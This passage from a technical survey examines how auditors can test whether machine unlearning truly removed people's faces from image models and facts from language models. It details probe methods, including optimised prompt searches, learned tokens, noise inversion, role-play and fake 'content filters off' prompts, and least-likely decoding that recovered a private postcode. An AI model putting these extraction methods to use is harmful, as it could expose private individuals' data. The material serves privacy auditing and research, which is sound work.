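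A stronger version of the test estimates the expected loss for each record separately, by training several models with the record and several without it. This test would flag 3.0 as suspiciously low for that address. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024). They found that the commonly used tests overestimated how much privacy unlearning provides, and that some unlearning methods protected certain records while exposing others more.

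Gradient ascent can also defeat a test that checks only for low losses, because it can push the loss on a forgotten record far above the loss on text the model has never seen. Even a strong membership test applies only to particular records, so it provides evidence about the influence claim but not the recovery claim.

### Telling "forgot" from "never learned"

Outside auditors rarely have a retrained reference model. SVELA, a shared task at the Italian language-technology evaluation EVALITA in February 2026, tested what they can do without one. Participants received a model that had been through an unknown unlearning procedure, along with questions about FAME's invented people. For each person, they had to decide whether the model had retained the information, forgotten it or never learned it.

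Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, computed summary statistics of the logits behind each answer, such as their spread, and trained simple classifiers on them. Their metric was macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the three categories and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. They reached 0.32 with the smaller model and 0.33 with the larger one, against 0.28 and 0.29 for the organisers' baseline. For single facts, the scores were 0.29 and 0.28.

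Random guessing among three equally common categories would score about 0.33. The categories may not have been equally common, which would lower that figure, but the results are still close to useless for judging a real claim. Berta and Cerquitelli are more positive and conclude that the logits capture meaningful differences between the categories. One team's attempt doesn't show that the task is impossible, but for now an auditor who has only the changed model probably can't tell from its confidence whether it ever held information about someone.

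### What zero hits allow

Suppose an auditor runs a probe n times and never sees the target. If the true recovery rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts without a hit | Recovery rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
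| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the detector recognises every genuine likeness. If the positive control shows that the detector recognises only 80% of them, the auditor should divide the limit by 0.8, which raises a limit of 5.8% to 7.3%.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. An image model produces the same picture every time it starts from the same noise with the same prompt and settings, and a language model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so 3,000 such runs count as one. Even 3,000 different pictures from a single prompt give a limit for that prompt only, so the auditor should spread the attempts over many prompts and report which ones were used.

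Whether a 0.1% rate is low enough depends on how many pictures someone can generate. A person who has downloaded the weights can easily generate 10,000, and about ten of them would show the target.

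## Trying to bring the face back through an image model's inputs

An auditor who enters the target's name 3,000 times without seeing her face has tested only one kind of input. Other probes leave the weights unchanged and vary the prompt, the vectors computed from it, or the noisy image that generation starts from.

These probes need different levels of access, and some need much more information about the person than others. If a probe starts from a photograph of her, the resulting likeness may come more from the photograph than from the model's memory. The table lists the probes roughly by the access they need, with sizes for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

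| Probe | What the auditor needs | What the auditor supplies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | The public service | A description |
| Optimised prompt | A text encoder, or the weights | Prompts or pictures, reduced to a few tokens |
| Learned word | The weights | About 25 photographs, reduced to 768 numbers |
| Masked picture | An editing tool | The rest of a photograph |
| Half-made picture | The changed model and the original | An early stage of her portrait |
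| Added noise | Control over the generation steps | Only her name |
| Text-free inversion | The weights | One picture, converted into 16,384 numbers |

### Describing the person without naming her

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, had GPT-4o write prompts that suggest a concept without naming it. As a positive control, they kept prompts that produced the concept in the original model, then tried them on models that had supposedly erased it. After the SPM method was used to erase Van Gogh's style, "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in that style. They tested 11 erasure methods, and many of the resulting models still produced the concept.

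The auditor can describe a celebrity by a famous role, a spouse or a well-known photograph. For a private individual, there may be no description that produces her face even in the original model, in which case this probe can't test anything. A very detailed description will also produce lookalikes, so the probe needs a negative control.

### Searching for a prompt that works

Software can find prompts that no person would think of, many of them gibberish. Ring-A-Bell computes the average difference between the text vectors of prompts that contain the concept and those of prompts that don't. It adds this difference to the vector of an ordinary prompt, then searches for tokens whose vector is close to the result. This needs only a text encoder, such as the public one from Stable Diffusion, and the auditor can then enter the prompt into a service whose model weights are secret.

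UnlearnDiffAtk uses the changed model itself. It mixes a picture of the target with static n, puts a few extra tokens in front of the prompt, and adjusts those tokens to minimise

‖n − predicted noise‖²

This is the loss that originally trained the model, but here the tokens change while the weights stay fixed. A string of tokens that helps the model predict the noise added to pictures of her will often make it generate pictures of her too.

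*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompt searches on models from which Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert had been erased. There were 50 test cases per person, and an attempt counted as a success only when a celebrity detector's top prediction was the right person. The erasure method ESD steers the name away from the face, while STEREO also trains against text vectors that bring the person back.

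| Prompt search | Access | Swift, ESD | Musk, ESD | Lambert, ESD | All three, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Black-box | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| MMA | Black-box | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| P4D | White-box | 98% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | White-box | 98% | 100% | 92% | 0% |

An auditor limited to black-box searches would have thought ESD fairly secure, but anyone with the weights could bring these people back almost every time. STEREO's zeros are impressive, but all five searches work through text, and STEREO trains the model to resist text-based searches.

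### Learning a substitute word

A text encoder first looks up a vector for each token, and the auditor can insert a vector that belongs to no real word. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, call this probe concept inversion. They collected 25 photographs each of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and searched for the vector v that minimised

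average of ‖n − predicted noise, given v‖²

over those photographs, with the weights frozen. After 5,000 training steps, they generated 500 pictures from "A photo of a [v]" and ran the celebrity detector on them. The table averages the results for the two actors. The original model's recognition rate was 91%.

| Method | How it blocks the person | Prompt with the name | Prompt with the learned word |
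|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Steers the name away from the face | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Weakens the link between name and picture | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| UCE | Gives the name a substitute's keys and values | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | Retrains the name to produce middle-aged people | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Retrains the name to produce clowns or middle-aged people | 4.8% | 67.1% |
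| Negative Prompt | Steers away from the name during generation | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Steers away during generation, depending on the prompt | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Recognition rose from 8% to 66% on average. (The paper's text gives 67%, but the figures in its table average 66%.) For the last two methods, Pham and colleagues had to adjust the search to cancel the steering, but an auditor with the weights could switch the steering off instead.

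These results don't establish that all seven models retained the actors' faces. The underlying technique, textual inversion, was designed to get a frozen model to generate something new to it, such as a user's own pet. A model that has learned thousands of faces might be able to generate a stranger's face from a well-chosen vector. If so, a recovery rate of 60% would be weak evidence that the models had retained the actors' faces.

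Pham and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They learned words for four film characters, and the results were much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who are rare or absent in the training data, than for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear often. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with zeros and one without. The model trained without zeros was worse at producing a zero from a learned word. Both results support their conclusion, but neither involves a real face. An auditor should run the same search with 25 photographs of someone the model never trained on, and use face embeddings to compare that person's recovery rate with the target's.

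*M-ErasureBench* (2025) also tests words learned on another model and then transferred to the erased one. This can show whether the erased model still maps an old vector to the same kind of picture. Pham and colleagues found that transfer also works in the other direction. A word for Van Gogh's style learned on an erased model produced that style in the original model too. The erasure had apparently left much of the connection between text vectors and pictures intact.

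### Handing the model part of a picture

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguished steering a model around a concept from destroying the concept. Lu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MACE) ran several probes on the same erased models. They erased ten objects and three art styles but no people, so their results are more useful for comparing probes than for predicting how often a face will return.

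One of Lu and colleagues' probes is inpainting, in which the auditor covers part of a picture and has the model fill in the gap. They covered a square in the middle, about a fifth of the picture, and had an image classifier label the result. The classifier recognised the object in 78% of the original model's pictures and in 62 to 69% of the erased models' pictures. These figures may overstate how much the erased models retained, because the classifier also saw the uncovered four-fifths of each picture.

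Scores for the filled square alone are more informative. For how well the filling matched the concept's name, the original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. For comparison, pictures that STEREO's model generated from the name scored 19.6. To test for a person, an auditor should cover the whole face, because an identity detector could identify the person from a visible jaw and hairline.

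Another probe has the original model start a picture and the erased model finish it. Lu and colleagues ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then used the erased model for the rest. Early steps settle the overall layout, so the erased model starts from a partial picture that strongly hints at what to draw.

A third probe adds extra random noise after every step, so that the model departs from the path the erasure trained it to follow. It needs no photograph and no search. Lu and colleagues made 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept's name. That selection inflates the score. A detector with a 1% false-match rate would wrongly match at least one of 24 images about 21% of the time, so a negative control should get 24 attempts too.

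The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The task vector method trains a model to draw the concept more strongly, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Higher is better in the last column, which covers concepts the model should keep.

| Method | Name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned word | Added noise | Handed over at step 5 | Handed over at step 10 | Other concepts |
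|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
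| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

RECE looks robust against UnlearnDiffAtk, but a learned word brings the concept back more than half the time. STEREO resists every probe except a picture supplied at step 10, which raises the recovery rate from 3% to 21%. The task vector method does well throughout the table, but its model filled in recognisable parts of *Starry Night* when Lu and colleagues covered the middle of the painting. Even for a single concept, the probes give different results. Added noise sometimes brought back a church after UnlearnDiffAtk and a learned word had both failed.

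The methods that best resist these probes also do the most damage to the model's images of other concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts only about half the time after STEREO or gradient ascent, compared with 75% after UCE. Some of the resistance may come from the model being worse at generating images in general, so an auditor should also run each probe on a few people the model was meant to retain. If the probe can't produce their faces either, its failure on the target is weak evidence that the model has forgotten that person.

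Part of the added-noise effect can be produced without a special probe by changing the sampler, the program that carries out the generation steps. The erased models almost never drew the concept with the usual deterministic sampler. With standard samplers that add fresh noise during generation, ESD-u's rate rose to 13 or 14%, UCE's to 17 or 18% and ESD-x's to about 20%. Many image programs let users choose the sampler, so the ordinary test with the person's name should cover several samplers.

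### Finding the static that leads to her face

With a deterministic sampler, each starting pattern of static leads to exactly one picture. Text-free inversion runs this process backwards from a picture of the target, looking for static from which the changed model, given an empty prompt, will redraw that picture. Erasure methods that work on the person's name have little influence because the prompt doesn't contain it.

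Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found such starting points for every erasure method they tested, and many different ones for a single picture. They also acknowledged a complication, which is that inversion can reproduce even scrambled images, though with lower quality and from less probable static.

Xiang and colleagues' probe, TINA+, tries to deal with this. Going backwards, the noisy picture at each step has to satisfy

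xₜ = C₁·xₜ₋₁ + C₂·(predicted noise in xₜ)

where C₁ and C₂ are known numbers. The unknown xₜ appears on both sides, so the usual shortcut uses the noise predicted for xₜ₋₁ instead. With an empty prompt, the small errors from this shortcut build up until the face is lost. TINA+ instead adjusts xₜ until the two sides nearly agree, with 25 corrections at each step. It then feeds the static it has found back into the same erased model.

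The targets were the 50 portraits of each celebrity that Xiang and colleagues had generated with the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. Against ESD, TINA+ brought back Swift's face in 96% of cases, Musk's in 98% and Lambert's in 94%, about as often as the best prompt searches. Against STEREO, where all five prompt searches had scored zero, the rates were 94%, 46% and 64% respectively.

TINA+ also outperformed learned words against STEREO, recovering Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases and a tench (a fish) in 66%, compared with 4% and 2% for a learned word. It also worked on PixArt, an image model that uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net design. After Xiang and colleagues had used ESD to erase parachutes from it, TINA+ recovered 42 of 50.

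### When an untrained network "remembers" Taylor Swift

Xiang and colleagues also ran the probe on a network with random weights. It had not been trained on pictures of anyone, so any recovery had to be false.

| Version of the probe | Taylor Swift "recovered" | Van Gogh "recovered" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 86% | 48% |
| With corrections at each step | 88% | 60% |
| Also starting from a partly noised picture | 60% | 28% |
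| Also with an energy rule (TINA+) | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows TINA, the version of the probe that the team presented at the CVPR conference earlier in 2026. A high TINA score on its own was not evidence that a model had retained information about anyone.

An empty network can do this if, for example, it always predicts zero noise. Each backward step then only multiplies the picture by C₁, so the "static" at the end is a very faint copy of the portrait. Generation undoes the multiplication and recovers the portrait that the auditor's input already contained.

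The energy rule looks for such faint copies. The energy of a noisy picture is the sum of its squared numbers, and for a genuine mixture of picture and static it should be about

a²‖x₀‖² + b²D

where a and b are the shares of picture and static, and D is how many numbers the latent contains. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, D is 16,384. Near the end b² is almost 1, so real static has an energy of about 16,384, while a faint copy has almost none. TINA+ penalises any xₜ whose energy is more than ten standard deviations too low, which at the last step means about 11% too low.

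Under this rule the untrained network scored 0%, and Xiang and colleagues take TINA+'s success on erased models as stronger evidence that visual knowledge survives. The correction was clearly necessary, but the control is too weak to support that conclusion. An untrained network can't turn noise into any face, so its score shows that the corrected probe needs a network that can generate images, but not whether that network must also retain Taylor Swift's likeness.

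There are good reasons to doubt that it must. People routinely use inversion to edit their own photographs, most of which the model has never seen. Arc2Face can draw a stranger from an embedding of 512 numbers, while TINA+ supplies 16,384 numbers chosen to reproduce one particular portrait. The rule checks only a single sum, so static with the right total energy could still carry a good deal of information about her face.

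TINA+'s scores also vary little between erasure methods. For churches, TINA+ succeeded in 78 to 94% of cases against eight methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates ranged from 4% to 98%. All eight methods may have left the model's visual knowledge largely intact, as Xiang and colleagues believe, but a probe that mainly measured whether the model could still draw would produce the same pattern.

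Xiang and colleagues plotted the starting static for four erased objects and found no clear grouping by object, but the activations it produced inside the network did form separate groups. This suggests that the network itself contributes some of the information needed to recreate the objects. The evidence would be stronger if the same groups did not appear in a competent network that had never learned those objects.

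The missing control is a model that draws faces well but has never seen the person. Retraining Stable Diffusion without Swift would be far too expensive, but an auditor could get most of the benefit by changing the face instead of the model:

1. Have the original model draw 50 portraits of invented people, in the same style as the portraits of the target.
2. Run TINA+ on the erased model with both sets of portraits.
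3. Use face embeddings to measure how often each person comes back, with the same threshold for both sets.

The model did not learn those invented faces from photographs of any particular person. Swift's rate of 94% would therefore be strong evidence of memory if the invented faces returned 5% of the time, but no evidence if they returned about 90% of the time. The control would also help to explain Musk's lower rate of 46%, which might mean that STEREO had removed more of his face or that it had damaged the model's ability to draw faces in general. Photographs of real people who were absent from the training data would provide a second control, in case the model can redraw its own invented faces unusually easily.

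TINA+ shows that a STEREO-treated model can still produce a recognisable Taylor Swift from suitable starting noise, which contradicts any claim that the model can't produce her face. Until someone runs this control, the result doesn't show that her face is easier to recover from that model than from one never trained on images of her. The probe is also of little use to an abuser, since it returns roughly the picture they already had.

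### The best results for robust erasure

The strongest published results for erasing several people at once, at least against prompt searches, are in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The method changes only the text encoder. A small classifier learns to distinguish the vectors of prompts that name a celebrity from those of matching prompts that don't, and the encoder learns to produce vectors that the classifier gets wrong. Another loss keeps the vectors of the matching prompts close to their original values.

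After TEA erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the detector recognised them in under 1% of pictures generated from their names. It still recognised 82.6% of other celebrities, down from 89.8%. At least 96.8% of the pictures of erased people contained a face, so the low recognition rate wasn't caused by a failure to draw people. DES, another method that changes the text encoder, produced a face in only 75% of such pictures.

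Farashah and colleagues then tested the models with UnlearnDiffAtk on 50 pictures and Ring-A-Bell on 250. They ran Ring-A-Bell as a white-box probe, a harder test than the black-box version in Xiang and colleagues' study. GLoCE, listed in the table, adds a small module for each erased person.

| Method | Recovered by UnlearnDiffAtk | Recovered by Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | 4% | 0.8% |
| DES | 6% | 1.2% |
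| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% |
| GLoCE | 38% | 14% |
| UCE | 76% | 8.4% |
| ESD | 92% | 16% |

TEA's figures correspond to two pictures out of 50 and two out of 250. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, it beats AdvUnlearn and DES by only one picture, and two hits in 50 could reflect a true rate as high as 12%. But the gap between these three methods and ESD or UCE is too large to be chance. For a hosted service where users can only type prompts, this is good evidence that a provider can block one person without ruining the model's pictures of everyone else.

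Farashah and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the person can return. The rate at which she appears for prompts that name her can't exceed the rate for harmless prompts plus half of a measure of how well a classifier could tell the two groups' vectors apart. This limit applies to an average over a given collection of prompts. It doesn't cover the probes, because an optimised string of gibberish may lie far outside that collection.

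There is still little evidence from probing models that have had real people erased. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues erased four celebrities in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026), but they ran adversarial probes only on a model from which they had erased nudity. They chose nudity because many different words can evoke it, which makes it harder to defend against prompt searches. That reasoning hardly applies to a learned word or text-free inversion, because neither depends on finding a synonym.

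TEA's tests on newer image models don't include people either, but they show how much a result can depend on the detector. After Farashah and colleagues used TEA to erase nudity from FLUX, one detector found nudity in 48% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures, while another found it in 16% of the same pictures. Many of the first detector's hits showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. An auditor testing for a face should also look at the pictures counted as matches before reporting a rate.

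TEA leaves the noise predictor unchanged, and Farashah and colleagues didn't test TEA with text-free inversion. AdvUnlearn in its usual form also changes only the text encoder, and TINA+ recovered nudity and four kinds of object from it in 80 to 92% of cases. TINA+ would probably do about as well against TEA. With TEA, an auditor wouldn't need a negative control to know whether the face was still in the weights, because the network that draws the face has the same weights as before unlearning.

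## Trying to bring the facts back from a language model's answers and probabilities

An auditor who can only read a chatbot's answers can still reword her questions and repeat them. If she also has the model's logits, she can look for facts that never appear in its answers.

### Asking in a different way

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared six unlearning methods on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which they had first trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors. The team was from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft publicised the work in a blog post on 30 November, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

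Two of the six methods only add material to the prompt. Their forget quality, TOFU's measure of how closely a model matches a retrained reference, fell to nearly zero as the number of authors to forget grew. The researchers therefore probed only the four methods that change the weights.

The test covered two authors the model was supposed to have forgotten, with 20 questions about each. A second language model rewrote every question in eight styles, including role-play, appeals to academic research and fake system instructions. If a question failed to draw out the answer, the second model reworded it and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 against the true answer, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. AltPO, in the table, trains the model to prefer plausible false answers.

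| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate, all styles | Recovery rate, multiple choice | Recovery rate, completing a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Some replies can only have come from memory. When a prompt claimed that content filters were off, the NPO model reproduced a 27-word sentence about one author's parents, word for word. Other replies are much weaker evidence of memory. The paper's main example is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the SimNPO model correctly gave as Kuwait City. His surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had never encountered him would probably give the same answer.

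The scoring was also unreliable. One researcher checked ten replies without seeing their scores and disagreed with the verdict on three. In one of them, the model had described a florist and a game developer as an architect and a journalist, and the reply still scored 0.739. In another, a correct reply scored 0.190 and just missed the threshold.

Gupta and colleagues don't report the recovery rate for a model that never trained on these two authors. If that rate were 10%, NPO would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original model and one that knew nothing about them, but if it were 70%, NPO would have closed more than four fifths. Without this control, their figures show that forget quality is a poor guide to what a determined questioner can get, but not how much the models remembered.

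The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without the persuasive wording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked. This test counted a leak when a reply shared enough words with the true answer, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table. If the true answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would have shared almost no words with them. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which is roughly what that flaw would produce. An auditor should translate the replies before scoring them.

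### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests make the model choose the most likely token at every step, whereas chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier example of Jackie Chan's birthplace, "Hong" still had a probability of 0.02 after unlearning, so a test that always takes the most likely token will never show it. With random picks, "Hong" appears in about one reply in 50, and "Kong" is then almost certain to follow. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in unlearned models, where one unlikely token made the rest of the forgotten answer likely.

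If each reply has a probability p of containing the fact, the chance that at least one of k independent replies contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02, this is 2% for one reply, 64% for 50 and 92% for 128.

The auditor doesn't need a new batch of replies for every k. If she collects n replies and c of them contain the fact, she can estimate the chance as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. This is the share of all possible batches of k that would include at least one hit.

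Sampling settings strongly affect what an auditor can learn by repeating a question. Top-p, a common one, limits the choice to the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At 0.2, if the likeliest token has a probability above 0.2, it is the only one left, so asking again mostly produces the same reply. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that extra replies added very little at 0.2 and a lot at 1.0. An auditor should use the widest setting available to users, because a provider could otherwise pass the test by choosing a narrow one.

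The researchers then removed 20 authors from a model with a billion weights and collected 200 replies to each question. The table gives the average chance of at least one correct reply. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they included a retrained model as a reference.

| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
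| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The reference model had never trained on these authors, yet with 128 attempts it got 62% of the questions right. A test on news articles shows how this can happen. One question was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the article gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 replies, presumably because it tried several numbers close to 666.

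NPO's 74.5% is about halfway between the scores of the original model and the reference, so it doesn't mean that the model remembered three quarters of the facts. This is still a failure, but a smaller one than the paper implies when it claims that unlearning gives only an "illusion of forgetting".

RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked replies to the forget set. They present its 4.1% result as almost no leakage. But a model that had never encountered these authors would guess right far more often, so RULE seems to have trained the model to avoid the correct answers. That may be good enough for a service whose users see only answers, but someone who can see the probabilities can learn as much from an answer the model avoids as from one it prefers.

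### Letting a program search for the question

Repeating one question relies on luck. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, instead used a language model to improve the question:

1. The question-writing model produces 1,500 versions of the original question.
2. The unlearned model answers them, and a judge model scores how much of the true answer each reply reveals.
3. The program keeps the 20 best versions and has the question-writer change them, drastically if they scored badly and slightly if they scored well.
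4. The search repeats with smaller batches and stops at the first clear leak, or after five rounds and 4,220 questions.

They tested this on models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors. The table shows the share of the 400 facts that each approach recovered.

| Method | Asked once | 1,000 replies | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| Trained to prefer "I don't know" | 0% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
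| NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |

REBEL had up to four times as many attempts as repeated sampling, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the extra attempts probably don't explain the whole difference, because for NPO, going from 500 replies to 1,000 raised recovery by only one percentage point.

A bigger problem is that the question-writing model is given the true answer. Its instructions forbid it to include the answer in the question, but it sometimes does. One question asked where an author named Hina Ameen grew up. The unlearned model gave the right city, Karachi, on the first attempt, but the judge scored that reply only 0.20 and the search continued. The final "successful" question asked the model to reflect on "your childhood in Karachi", so any model could have written about Karachi in reply.

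Other questions contain strong hints. To recover the fact that an author writes in the *Star Wars* genre, REBEL used a question about which "universe" his work enchants. This is much easier than the original question about his genre, although *Star Wars* is still one of many possible answers.

These rates are lower than those of Gupta and colleagues, who borrowed REBEL's approach. The two studies differed in the model, the number of forgotten authors and the scoring. Rybak and colleagues' judge typically rejected replies that scored about 0.8, while Gupta and colleagues counted any reply that scored above 0.2.

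An auditor who uses such a search should discard any question that contains the answer. She should also run the full search, with the same number of attempts, on a model that never knew the person. Reusing the questions that worked on the unlearned model isn't enough, because the search tailored them to that model.

### Clues that leave out the name

Unlearning usually trains on questions that name the person, so the model may still be able to identify her from a description. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and asks which of several other facts is about the same person. The wrong options describe people of the same gender, generation and level of fame, so the answer is harder to find by elimination.

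Their main case is Elon Musk. They applied three methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using a forget set of 300 questions and answers about him. The clue questions include only those the original model had answered correctly, so its score on them is 100% by design. The second column shows how closely the model's answers matched the true ones when the question named Musk.

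| Method | Match when asked by name | Clue questions about Musk | Reasoning that names Musk | Clue questions about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58% | 94% | 77% |
| Gradient difference with KL | 0.28 | 69% | 90% | 74% |
| NPO with KL | 0.11 | 65% | 92% | 76% |

The unlearned model's reasoning is the strongest evidence here, because it included Musk's name for nine questions in ten. One question gave a clue about Hyperloop, a transport scheme that Musk proposed. The model wrote his name in its reasoning, then picked the option about his company Neuralink. A model that had never encountered Musk couldn't have produced his name from that clue.

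Maharjan and Liu conclude that these methods remove direct recall but leave the associations. For Qwen, only the NPO result fits that conclusion well. With the other two methods, the answers to questions that named Musk hardly changed, although the probability of the true answers fell. The clue scores also fell by about a quarter for people the model was meant to remember, so the drop for Musk is less specific to him than it looks. After the same methods were applied to a Llama model, it scored only 35 to 40% on the Musk clues, but its scores for other people fell sharply too.

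Maharjan and Liu also used NPO on less famous people. Their names never appeared in the model's reasoning, but it still answered 60 to 90% of the clue questions correctly. The researchers believe the model had linked the facts directly to each other, without going through the name. That's possible, but a model can also match two facts because they are about similar subjects. For an obscure person, this test needs a control model that never learned about her. It would be simpler to describe her, ask the model who she is and count how often it gives her name.

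An outside auditor may not be able to repeat the Musk test on a commercial chatbot, since many services hide or summarise the reasoning, but can still examine the refusals. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes a probe that needs only text access and some of the data the model was meant to keep. It identifies forgotten names, inserts them into question templates and ranks the resulting questions by how strongly the model refuses them. If a chatbot answers questions about a woman and about a clinic, but refuses any question that mentions both, the refusals reveal the connection she wanted removed.

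### What the probabilities should look like

With logits, an auditor can measure the probability of the true answer, but she needs a baseline to compare it with. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports the average probability that models gave to the most informative words in TOFU answers. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, the average was 0.95 for the original model and 0.38 for the retrained reference, which could predict these words partly from the question and the rest of the sentence. NPO lowered the average only to 0.53, while gradient ascent lowered it to 0.31, below the reference.

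Pushing the true answer's probability far below the reference makes that answer stand out. For example, suppose the second character of a woman's postcode is 5, and the auditor knows that it must be a digit. The table shows made-up probabilities for three models.

| Model | Probability of 5 | Probability of each other digit | Least likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.01 | Any digit except 5 |
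| After gradient ascent | 0.0001 | Between 0.02 and 0.40 | 5 |
| Flat | 0.10 | 0.10 | None stands out |

After gradient ascent, the model answers with a wrong digit, which an ordinary test would count as forgetting. But the auditor can find the right digit by picking the least likely one. If the probabilities are flat, this works no better than a random guess. A retrained reference's probabilities wouldn't be perfectly flat, as they might be higher for digits that are common in postcodes. But those differences would be unrelated to this woman's postcode, so they wouldn't help the auditor either.

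### Choosing the least likely answer

Hu and colleagues used this idea to probe their models of 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They gave the unlearned model a question followed by the start of the answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". At each step, the program chose the least likely of the permitted characters (a letter, then a digit, and so on).

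When asked directly for Zimmerman's postcode, the model that had unlearned it through gradient ascent with KL produced a meaningless string of digits, but the probe produced the correct postcode, N5J2E7. The probe recovered 97% of the characters in the postcodes this model was meant to forget, although the result covers only five people. Random guessing would match about 7% of the characters and get a whole postcode right about once in 17.6 million attempts.

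Hu and colleagues also ran the probe on a model trained without the forgotten records. Its error stayed the same for postcodes and insurance numbers and moved slightly up or down for the other two facts, as expected by chance. This comparison makes their result more convincing than the recovery rates of Gupta and colleagues or Rybak and colleagues, because it shows the probe doesn't produce correct answers by itself.

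Longer unlearning with gradient difference made the leak worse, because the model's least likely answers became more accurate even as its ordinary answers became less accurate. Some high learning rates stopped the probe from recovering the facts, but they also erased much of the model's knowledge about everyone else.

A model trained to say "I don't know" may still rank the true answer just behind its refusals, so testing it requires the opposite probe, in which the program rules out refusals and takes the most likely permitted character. The table gives the average error for DeepSeek-7B on a scale from 0 (a perfect answer) to 1.

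| Forgotten fact | Ordinary answer | Refusals ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |

For years of birth, an error of 0.03 means that the answers were wrong by an average of about seven months.

NPO resisted this probe better, and choosing the most likely characters barely reduced its errors. The researchers then kept the N most likely postcodes instead of one, and measured how close the best of them was to the true postcode. With ten or more candidates, the best one was closer than the best of N random postcodes. This suggests some information remained, but a retrained model searched the same way would have been a better control than random guessing. Rounding the weights to lower precision, which other researchers had used to bring facts back, recovered little on its own.

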